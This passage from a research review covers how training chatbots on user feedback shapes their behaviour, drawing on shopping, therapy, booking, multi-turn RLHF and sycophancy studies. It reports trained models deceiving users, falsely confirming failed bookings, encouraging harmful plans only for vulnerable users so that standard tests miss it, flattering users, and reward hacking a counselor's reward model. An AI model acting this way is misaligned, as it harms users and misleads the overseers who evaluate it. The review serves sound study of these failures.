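The trained chatbots also made more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A rater who checked each sentence for accuracy would miss these statements. In a statistical model of the shoppers' decisions, they were associated with a drop in utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after.

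Some of the effects carried over to tasks unrelated to shopping. In RLHS, the researchers tested their shopping models on TrustLLM, a collection of tests of trustworthiness:

| TrustLLM measure | Original Llama 3 | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on hallucination tests | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Answers that shift with the user's stated preference | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
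| Refusals to reveal private information | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Hindsight training also gave higher accuracy than immediate ratings on TruthfulQA, a test with questions designed to elicit false answers. The improvements from hindsight training are clearer than the harm from immediate ratings, which changed some TrustLLM scores by only a point or two. *Machine Bullshit* also reports smaller effects outside the shopping task. Four kinds of misleading language became 27 to 58 percentage points more common in that task, but only 8 to 10 points more common across a wider range of advice scenarios.

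### Hindsight, or simply more information?

These experiments are highly simplified. A language model playing the customer supplied the training ratings, the chatbots were small, and the outcomes were simple and immediate. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. Its preferred store matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still match all ten about 11% of the time.

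A more basic problem is that the hidden fact already existed during the conversation. A television's resolution is fixed before anyone buys it, so a rater with the product table could have caught the lie about 8K immediately. Liang and colleagues present their work as a study of mistaken predictions rather than the hidden information that Lang and colleagues analyzed, but the shopping task involves both. The experiment didn't include immediate ratings from customers who could see the table. Without that comparison, it is good evidence for checking facts before rating but weaker evidence about outcomes that nobody could look up, such as whether a new job will suit someone.

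Hindsight ratings also depend on which part of the outcome the rater sees. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at \$770 and \$950. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings claimed that only the \$950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it, for a utility of $770/950 = 0.81$. The customer then learned that the racks were adjustable but heard nothing about the cheaper dishwasher, and so had no reason to give a lower hindsight rating. In a version that Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, the customer gets the full information, which real shoppers seldom have.

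### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Users of a chatbot can reward it for things that a paid rater would reject. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model might exploit this. They started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In each round, Llama talked with simulated users, and a language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both groups, and began another round.

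| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful, and likes support for it | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something risky, and enjoys it if they do | To leave out the risks |
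| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals their own view | To agree, however extreme the view |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

The false booking confirmations are another example of the hidden-failure problem, because they received good ratings while honest reports of errors received bad ones. A traveler would discover that the confirmation was false at the airport, long after the rating.

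Hindsight ratings can still come too early to reflect harm, as when someone rates a cake within hours of eating it. In the action-advice setting, the simulated users acted before giving their later ratings, but those who took the harmful step reported a good experience, so the model learned to push people toward it.

### Targeting a small minority

Because most people who ask for help with a gambling problem don't want to be told to keep gambling, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Users whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while those described as independent didn't. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still targeted vulnerable users when their profiles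 didn't openly call them gullible.

The standard solution for preference training helps explain this. It sets the probabilities of replies separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes any information the model has about the user. The best reply to a vulnerable user therefore depends only on the rewards for replies to that user, not on how common such users are, so sensible ratings from the other 98% don't offset ratings from the vulnerable 2%. In practice, the share of vulnerable users matters only because the model needs enough examples to learn the difference between the two groups. Paid raters offer some protection, since the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its reply.

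This kind of targeting is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with vulnerable users. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity often showed little change even in models trained entirely on vulnerable users, and they showed no difference when vulnerable users made up 2% of the training group.

### Remedies that sometimes backfired

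Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to each round of training. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was under control.

They also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting, and some harmful behavior survived. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Training still rewarded the model for not admitting the error, and this tactic is hard for a filter to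 distinguish from ordinary conversation.

### How realistic the simulated users are

Some features of these settings are plainly artificial: the booking tool always fails, and risky choices lead to good experiences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both, and argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. That is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously. But the researchers decided which users were vulnerable and what those users would reward, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist and the model can recognize them, not how many of them there are.

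*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later measured how far simulated users differ from people. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also volunteered more information and complained less. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

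GPT-5.1 also rated the agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale. Its ratings were much higher than people's for how human the agent seemed, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task. Adding the same amount to every reply's score would not harm preference training, but training on ratings skewed like these would put too much weight on manner.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success with US participants on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. For the shopping and therapy experiments, the main concern is probably that cooperative simulated users are too trusting. Liang and colleagues' human study partly addresses this concern for shopping, since real people also bought unsuitable items on the chatbot's advice. However, those participants had no other source of information,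 while a real shopper can read the label. Williams and colleagues had no human participants.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that models trained as assistants imitate users poorly, which has led researchers to train simulators on human data instead. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated ratings with real users' ratings of 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Ratings from purpose-trained simulators correlated better with the users' ratings than those from models merely instructed to play a user. The users rated whole conversations but not their later outcomes, so a simulator could match their ratings closely and still repeat their mistakes about those outcomes.

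### Real users and real delays

Meta has trained a model on feedback from real users, with milder effects than in the simulations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team fitted a reward model to a million examples and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, with at least a million prompts for each:

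| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Han and colleagues mostly looked for changes in tone by reading examples and measuring sentiment, so they could easily have missed harmful advice to a small group. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependent users seem most likely to be.

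A heart is still an immediate rating, but Han and colleagues chose it partly because it was linked to later behavior. When the share of replies with hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and people can return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings from real people about their own conversations. Eight participants installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate chatbot conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When a related email later arrived, the extension prompted them to rate the conversation again. Over two weeks it collected 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair.

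Participants often changed their ratings, usually lowering them. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose three times. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

This is the most direct evidence here about how real users' ratings change over time, but it's limited. The researchers tested five qualities, and only the fall in trust was statistically significant ($p = 0.045$), so that result could easily have arisen by chance. About 69% of the conversations were about homework. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice, and repeated questions may make people more critical, as one participant reported. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also mention hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterward that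 an outcome was obvious all along.

The study didn't train a model on the delayed ratings. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) adapts reinforcement learning to rewards that arrive late, but its delays last a few training steps and it is tested on a toy problem. A developer who waited two days for each rating would face a different difficulty, because the model in training would have changed many times before the rating arrived.

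## Training on whole conversations instead of single replies

Some consequences of a reply, such as a bad trip or purchase, may take days to appear, but many appear within a minute, when the user writes back. Training that scores each reply separately doesn't account for either kind. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that let the conversation continue before anyone judges it, so a reply can be rewarded for its benefits later in the conversation.

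### A question that rates badly now

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a toast for their sister's wedding. The chatbot could reply with a polished 400-word toast about childhood summers at a lake, or it could ask, "How long should it be, and is there a story about her you'd like to include?" A rater comparing the two replies will probably choose the toast, because it does what the user asked and the question hasn't produced anything yet.

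The toast rates higher than the question as a single reply, but it leads to a worse conversation. After the toast, the user objects that the family never went near a lake and that the speech can last only a minute. The chatbot shortens the toast and moves the story to a beach, and the user gives up. After the question, the user mentions that their sister once drove four hours to bring them soup. The chatbot writes a one-minute toast about the soup, and the user is happy with it.

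Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chatbots often guess what an ambiguous request means because raters judge only single replies. They propose "double-turn" preferences, in which raters answer the model's clarifying question and see its next reply before they choose. Suppose two people ask the same question about football, but one means soccer and the other means American football. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean can lead to the right answer for both and score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

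The experiments with double-turn preferences used simulated users in place of raters and questions with short factual answers. Models trained on these preferences matched the answers users expected 4 to 5% better than models trained on standard preferences. This method accounts for only one exchange ahead. Two other methods from 2024 cover conversations of any fixed length, and later work builds on them.

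### Comparing conversations from start to finish

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, have the rater read two complete conversations and choose the better one. They give the example of a seller asking too high a price, which may look like a mistake on its own but work well as part of a bargaining strategy.

A single verdict on a ten-turn conversation doesn't reveal which turns deserve the credit, so the method needs a value for each reply. Let $x_h$ be the conversation up to turn $h$, $y_h$ the model's next reply and $x_{H+1}$ the finished conversation. The value of the reply is

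$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{P}(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum_{h'=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_{h'}] \;\Big|\; x_h, y_h\Big]$$

The first term is the probability that the rater prefers the finished conversation to one that a comparison model $\pi'$ generates from the same opening prompt. The second sums the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\mu$ over the remaining turns. If conversations that begin with the question about the toast beat the comparison model's 70% of the time, and those that begin with the lake story beat them 40% of the time, the values before the penalty are 0.7 and 0.4.

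Training repeats these steps:

1. The current model holds two complete conversations from the same opening prompt.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on comparisons of whole conversations, estimates which one a rater would prefer.
3. A second network learns to predict from an unfinished conversation how well it will end. Replies that lead to better endings than it predicted earn positive credit.
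4. The model becomes more likely to give those replies, subject to the drift penalty.

In the theoretical version, each update has nearly the same form as the standard solution for preference training, with $Q$ in place of the immediate reward. In logarithms, the update for a possible reply $y$ is

$$\ln \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\alpha\eta)\ln \pi_t(y) + \alpha\eta \ln \mu(y) + \eta\,Q(y) - c$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the constant $c$ makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, and the current model $\pi_t$ also serves as the comparison model. Shani and colleagues prove that the updates converge to a Nash equilibrium. As in Nash learning from human feedback, the players are competing versions of the chatbot, and the person it talks to isn't a player.

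The main test was a simulated lesson in which a teacher had to explain a topic to a student without knowing whether the student preferred discussions, lectures or hands-on activities. Small T5 language models played both parts, and Google's Gemini Ultra judged the lessons in place of human raters. The table gives the share of comparisons in which Gemini preferred lessons from the best version of the method.

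| Compared with | Models with 770 million parameters | Models with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example lessons only | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| RLHF on single replies | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| RLHF on whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

These margins are large, but Gemini also supplied the preferences used in training, so the results show how well the teacher learned to give lessons that Gemini rates highly. The study did not test what the student learned.

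One of the single-reply baselines helps explain the improvement. In it, the AI rater saw how the conversation continued after each of two replies before choosing between them. This worked no better than asking the rater to guess each reply's effect on the conversation. Shani and colleagues suggest that such ratings go out of date as the model changes during training, because they are based on continuations from the old model.

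In a second test, a model playing a car dealer tried to get a high price from a simulated customer. Training directly on the sale price gave an average of 58.4, and training on comparisons between conversations gave 58.6. Comparisons can therefore replace an explicit score fairly well when the result appears in the conversation. But the customer did not change during training, so the dealer never faced buyers who had learned its tactics, as it might have if it had trained against opponents that were also learning.

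### Two continuations from the same point

A common shortcut for multi-turn data is to treat everything before the last reply as a long prompt and train only on that reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, point out that another model usually wrote the earlier replies. Once deployed, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift.

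Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The current model talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn $h$.
2. From that point $s_h$, the model writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, and continues each conversation to the end.
3. A reward model scores the two complete conversations as $r$ and $r'$.
4. Training adjusts the new model $\pi$ so that its change in preference between the replies matches the difference in scores. It minimizes the average of

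$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y \mid s_h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s_h)}\right] - (r - r')\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model that held the conversations, and a larger $\eta$ allows bigger changes. The researchers then repeat the process with the updated model.

Suppose the conversation after the question about the toast scores 3, the one after the lake story scores 1, and $\eta$ is 1. A perfect fit multiplies the odds of asking the question by $e^2 = 7.39$. If a reward model scored only the immediate replies and rated the lake story one point higher, the same formula would divide those odds by 2.72.

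One pair of continuations can be misleading, since the user might have refused to answer the question and left. If the question scores two points higher than the other reply in three out of four pairs and two points lower in the fourth, the average difference is one point. The squared error is smallest when the model fits that average, which multiplies the odds of asking the question over giving the other reply by 2.72. Because both replies start from the same point, the method needs only the difference between their scores and can work without training a second network to predict how conversations will end.

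Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on conversations of up to five turns, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with those of the original Llama 3. The first three rows show versions of REBEL, the single-reply method that REFUEL extends.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average win rate |
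|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only, existing conversations | 51.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Last reply only, model's own conversations | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Every turn, existing conversations | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

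The usual shortcut made the model slightly worse than it was before training. Training the model on its own conversations and crediting replies for their effect on later turns each helped, and REFUEL combined the two. REFUEL's advantage appeared from the third turn, as one would expect from a method that rewards replies for setting up later ones. The differences are modest, however, and each win rate, based on 500 conversations, has a standard error of about two percentage points. The trained model beat the much larger Llama 3.1 only at the fourth and fifth turns and remained behind it on average.

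In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on one dataset and 79.6% on the other, while the best alternatives won 80.2% and 73.4%. Because the user couldn't answer clarifying questions, this experiment tests whether the model handles its own earlier replies well, but not whether it can get useful information from people.

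Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can match any strategy that its training conversations cover, provided the regression is accurate. Coverage matters because a model that never asks about the wedding during training can't learn how much the answer would have helped.

### Simulating what a reply will lead to

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards each reply based on simulations of how the conversation might continue. After a candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each score combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

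In one example, a simulated user wanted a Python function to split a text file into words. The original Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) immediately wrote one that also made everything lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences and then wrote a function that passed every test. A judge that rated only the immediate replies for helpfulness scored the original model's code higher, but the reward that took the next two or three turns into account was much higher for the trained model's question.

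Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance across three simulated tasks, compared with the same Llama model instructed to ask questions. Accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of code that passed its tests rose from 11% to 13%.

The researchers then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Participants exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the interaction every three turns. Those who used the trained model rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average. They were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and they finished 10.4% faster. As conversations got longer, ratings fell for the original model and rose for the trained one.

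This is good evidence that the trained assistant was more useful to people during the task, but weaker evidence that the longer horizon caused the improvement, because no participant used a version trained on immediate rewards. Wu and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, where the longer horizon did work better. The participants rated their own documents, so the study didn't measure what other readers thought of them.

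Training the model to ask for clarification also led it to ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, but also in 28% of cases where the question was already clear, up from 10%. One participant complained about having to repeat information they had already given.

### More turns with the same flawed reward model

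These methods change how far ahead outcomes count in training, but the model still learns from a human or automated judgment of the conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer horizon would stop a model from exploiting errors in that judgment.

Researchers trained a model from the Qwen family to act as a counselor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which another model plays a patient for ten turns and a judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 6. During training on single replies, the reward model's score kept rising, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many contained several questions at once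 or a list of options.

Training over several turns could plausibly have fixed this. A reward model that reads one reply can't tell that the counselor always begins the same way, but one that also sees the earlier replies could notice and penalize the repetition. Baldo and colleagues therefore let the counselor write up to four replies to a simulated patient and used the average of the reply scores as the reward:

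$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{h=1}^{4} r(x_h,y_h)$$

where $r(x_h,y_h)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y_h$, given the conversation so far. The same thing happened again. The reward model's score kept rising, while measured quality first improved and then fell. The model also learned some of the same habits, including the stacked questions and menus of options. Questions are what multi-turn training is often supposed to encourage, but a reward model that likes questions can also teach a counselor to ask too many.

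The experiment shows that adding turns doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. The methods from 2024 might not fail in the same way, because the reward here averaged four opinions about individual replies, and a rater who compared whole conversations might have found the repetition tiresome. But those methods also train against a learned model of the rater, which a language model could exploit.

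What did help was changing the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model examined a sample of 32 replies and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. It wrote descriptions of them, and a judge then subtracted half a point from the reward for each listed habit it found:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply has habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. With single replies, the MindEval score then peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In the multi-turn version, it also stayed high. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the known habits didn't work, because the counselor found new ones.

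The penalties can catch only habits that are visible in the text and have already appeared. The language model that wrote the penalties also played the patients and judged the conversations in MindEval, although two other judge models gave similar results. No real patients took part in the evaluation, so a high score means an AI judge rated the counseling as good.

### The other speaker is usually simulated

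These methods all need someone to reply to the model thousands of times during training, and developers almost always use another language model for this. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports a direct test of how much the choice of simulated user matters. The researchers trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training method the same, and 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

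An assistant trained with a language model that was simply told to play the user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time. That figure rose to 58.1% when the simulated user had learned from real people's messages. In a separate automated test, using a larger language model to play the user didn't help unless it had learned from real messages. The gap between the two assistants was largest in creative writing and negligible in mathematics and coding, where the right answer depends less on what the user says next.

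This seems to conflict with the CollabLLM result, since GPT-4o-mini also simulated the user there. Wu and colleagues rewarded success against a known solution, which may have limited the damage from an unrealistic user. The studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

Simulated users also tend to give complete answers. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in these users' messages with a marker for inaudible speech. In a customer-service test, a model trained with fully informative users succeeded in 53.9% of tasks when it received every sentence and 41.2% when about 40% were replaced. Neither training with sentences replaced in the same way nor an instruction that made the model ask five times as often after a gap reliably helped. Asking a single question at the right point helped much more than asking one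 after every gap.

Standard training is part of the difficulty because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If a booking succeeds, a useful question about a missing date and a pointless repeated search both count as good. Bao and colleagues had the model note what it needed, what was missing and what it had tried, then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. This method and a short warm-up on 33 example dialogues together raised success on a set of booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8% with the users who gave less information.

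Even the less helpful users in these experiments want the booking to succeed and only leave out information. None of them has a reason to mislead, unlike a car buyer who hides from the dealer how much they can pay.

### What happens after the last message

In WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots, 91% of conversations have five turns or fewer, so training on five turns can cover most conversations from beginning to end. This training still can't account for whether the wedding guests laughed, because the episode ends before the user gives the toast.

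Feedback on longer-term outcomes arrives less often. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) propose learning from feedback at several timescales. A system might get a reaction to every reply, weekly data on whether the user returned, and monthly data on whether they renewed a subscription. It first uses the frequent feedback to train a family of models with different priorities. It then needs the scarcer long-term feedback only to learn which model to use for each person.

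This can greatly reduce the amount of long-term data needed. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, short-term feedback was enough to learn 49 of them, and the number of long-term observations needed fell by about 98%. The reduction depends on the short-term and long-term goals being similar. If users enjoy replies that harm them later, short-term feedback may produce a family of models that contains no good options.

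Rastogi and colleagues tested the idea on five-turn conversations with simulated users such as a child and an expert. The higher level set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each kind of user. Training for the best individual replies led to worse conversations, because some replies that seemed acceptable on their own were harmful in context. Setting the balance according to satisfaction with the whole conversation worked better.

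A second test, with simulated users who wanted food suggestions, added a third, slower level of feedback. A system trained for immediate engagement did poorly on both longer-term measures. But all the long-term rewards in these experiments came from formulas or language models, because public datasets covering several timescales are scarce. The method also treats each person's circumstances as given, so it doesn't represent how months of advice might change what that person believes or wants.

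## Evidence from deployed chatbots and long studies of users

Most methods for judging a reply by its later effects have been tested only on simulated users. Companies already train models on feedback from real users, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a model trained on more of that feedback than before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

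OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination. The company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift larger. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

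A new reward can outweigh an old one that hasn't changed. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If training adds the thumbs score with weight $w$, the frank reply's lead is $1 - 2w$. With equal starting odds and $\beta = 0.5$, the model gives the frank reply 88% of the time under the standard solution when $w = 0$, 73% when $w = 0.25$ and 27% when $w = 0.75$. OpenAI hasn't given the real weights.

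To measure the contribution of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, OpenAI would need to train the same model with and without it. Neither of its two accounts reports such a comparison. The earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes this feedback as an ordinary part of how the company trains its models, so the amount of feedback, or what it was combined with, may matter more than whether a company uses it.

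The update also got through OpenAI's checks. Automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product in live use, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on these measures whether or not its advice is good, so the tests were a poor check on this change.

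OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B test results look good. In its first account, it also promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That weighting would help if people become less satisfied with a chatbot that isn't doing them any good, which doesn't always happen.

### Thumbs before and after the harm

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar problem in user ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to "disempower" users, by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions, received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The pattern was consistent across subject areas.

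When the distortion had actually happened, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average if it affected the user's value judgments or actions, but still above average if it affected the user's beliefs about reality.

A plausible explanation is that people who act on bad advice see the results, while people who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain. That would mean delayed ratings can catch some harms but not others. The comparison can't confirm this, because it covers different conversations with different people, all of whom chose to leave a rating. It still gives developers a reason to be cautious about training reward models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the paper also warns.

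### Sycophantic advice and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured what people thought of sycophantic advice and how it affected their plans. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

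The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum and read one reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
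|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologize. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. In the second experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted it less, but its sycophancy affected their judgment just as much.

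A reward model fitted to these quality ratings would learn to prefer sycophancy, but it is less clear how much harm that would do. Forum users had judged the imagined behavior to be wrong, but nobody judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may not have owed anyone an apology. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions right after the conversation and didn't follow up on whether anyone made peace. They also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral version, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval.

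A longer trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems of their choice in 12 sessions over three weeks, and 84% of them completed every session. The harm in the paper's title affects the user's dealings with other people, so a rater who judges only the chatbot's replies could not notice it.

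### A friendly chatbot over four weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tracked approval daily. It studied "relationship-seeking" behavior, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

The researchers controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) while it ran. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. This allowed finer control than written instructions, and users couldn't easily undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

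The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. It randomly assigned each person one of five versions of a chatbot, from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the others debated government policy. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session, 91% stayed to the end.

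| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How likeable, average over the month | +5.4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

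The improvement in mood also shrank over repeated sessions. The health scores combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a very small average effect, good or bad.

People became more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. They felt 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

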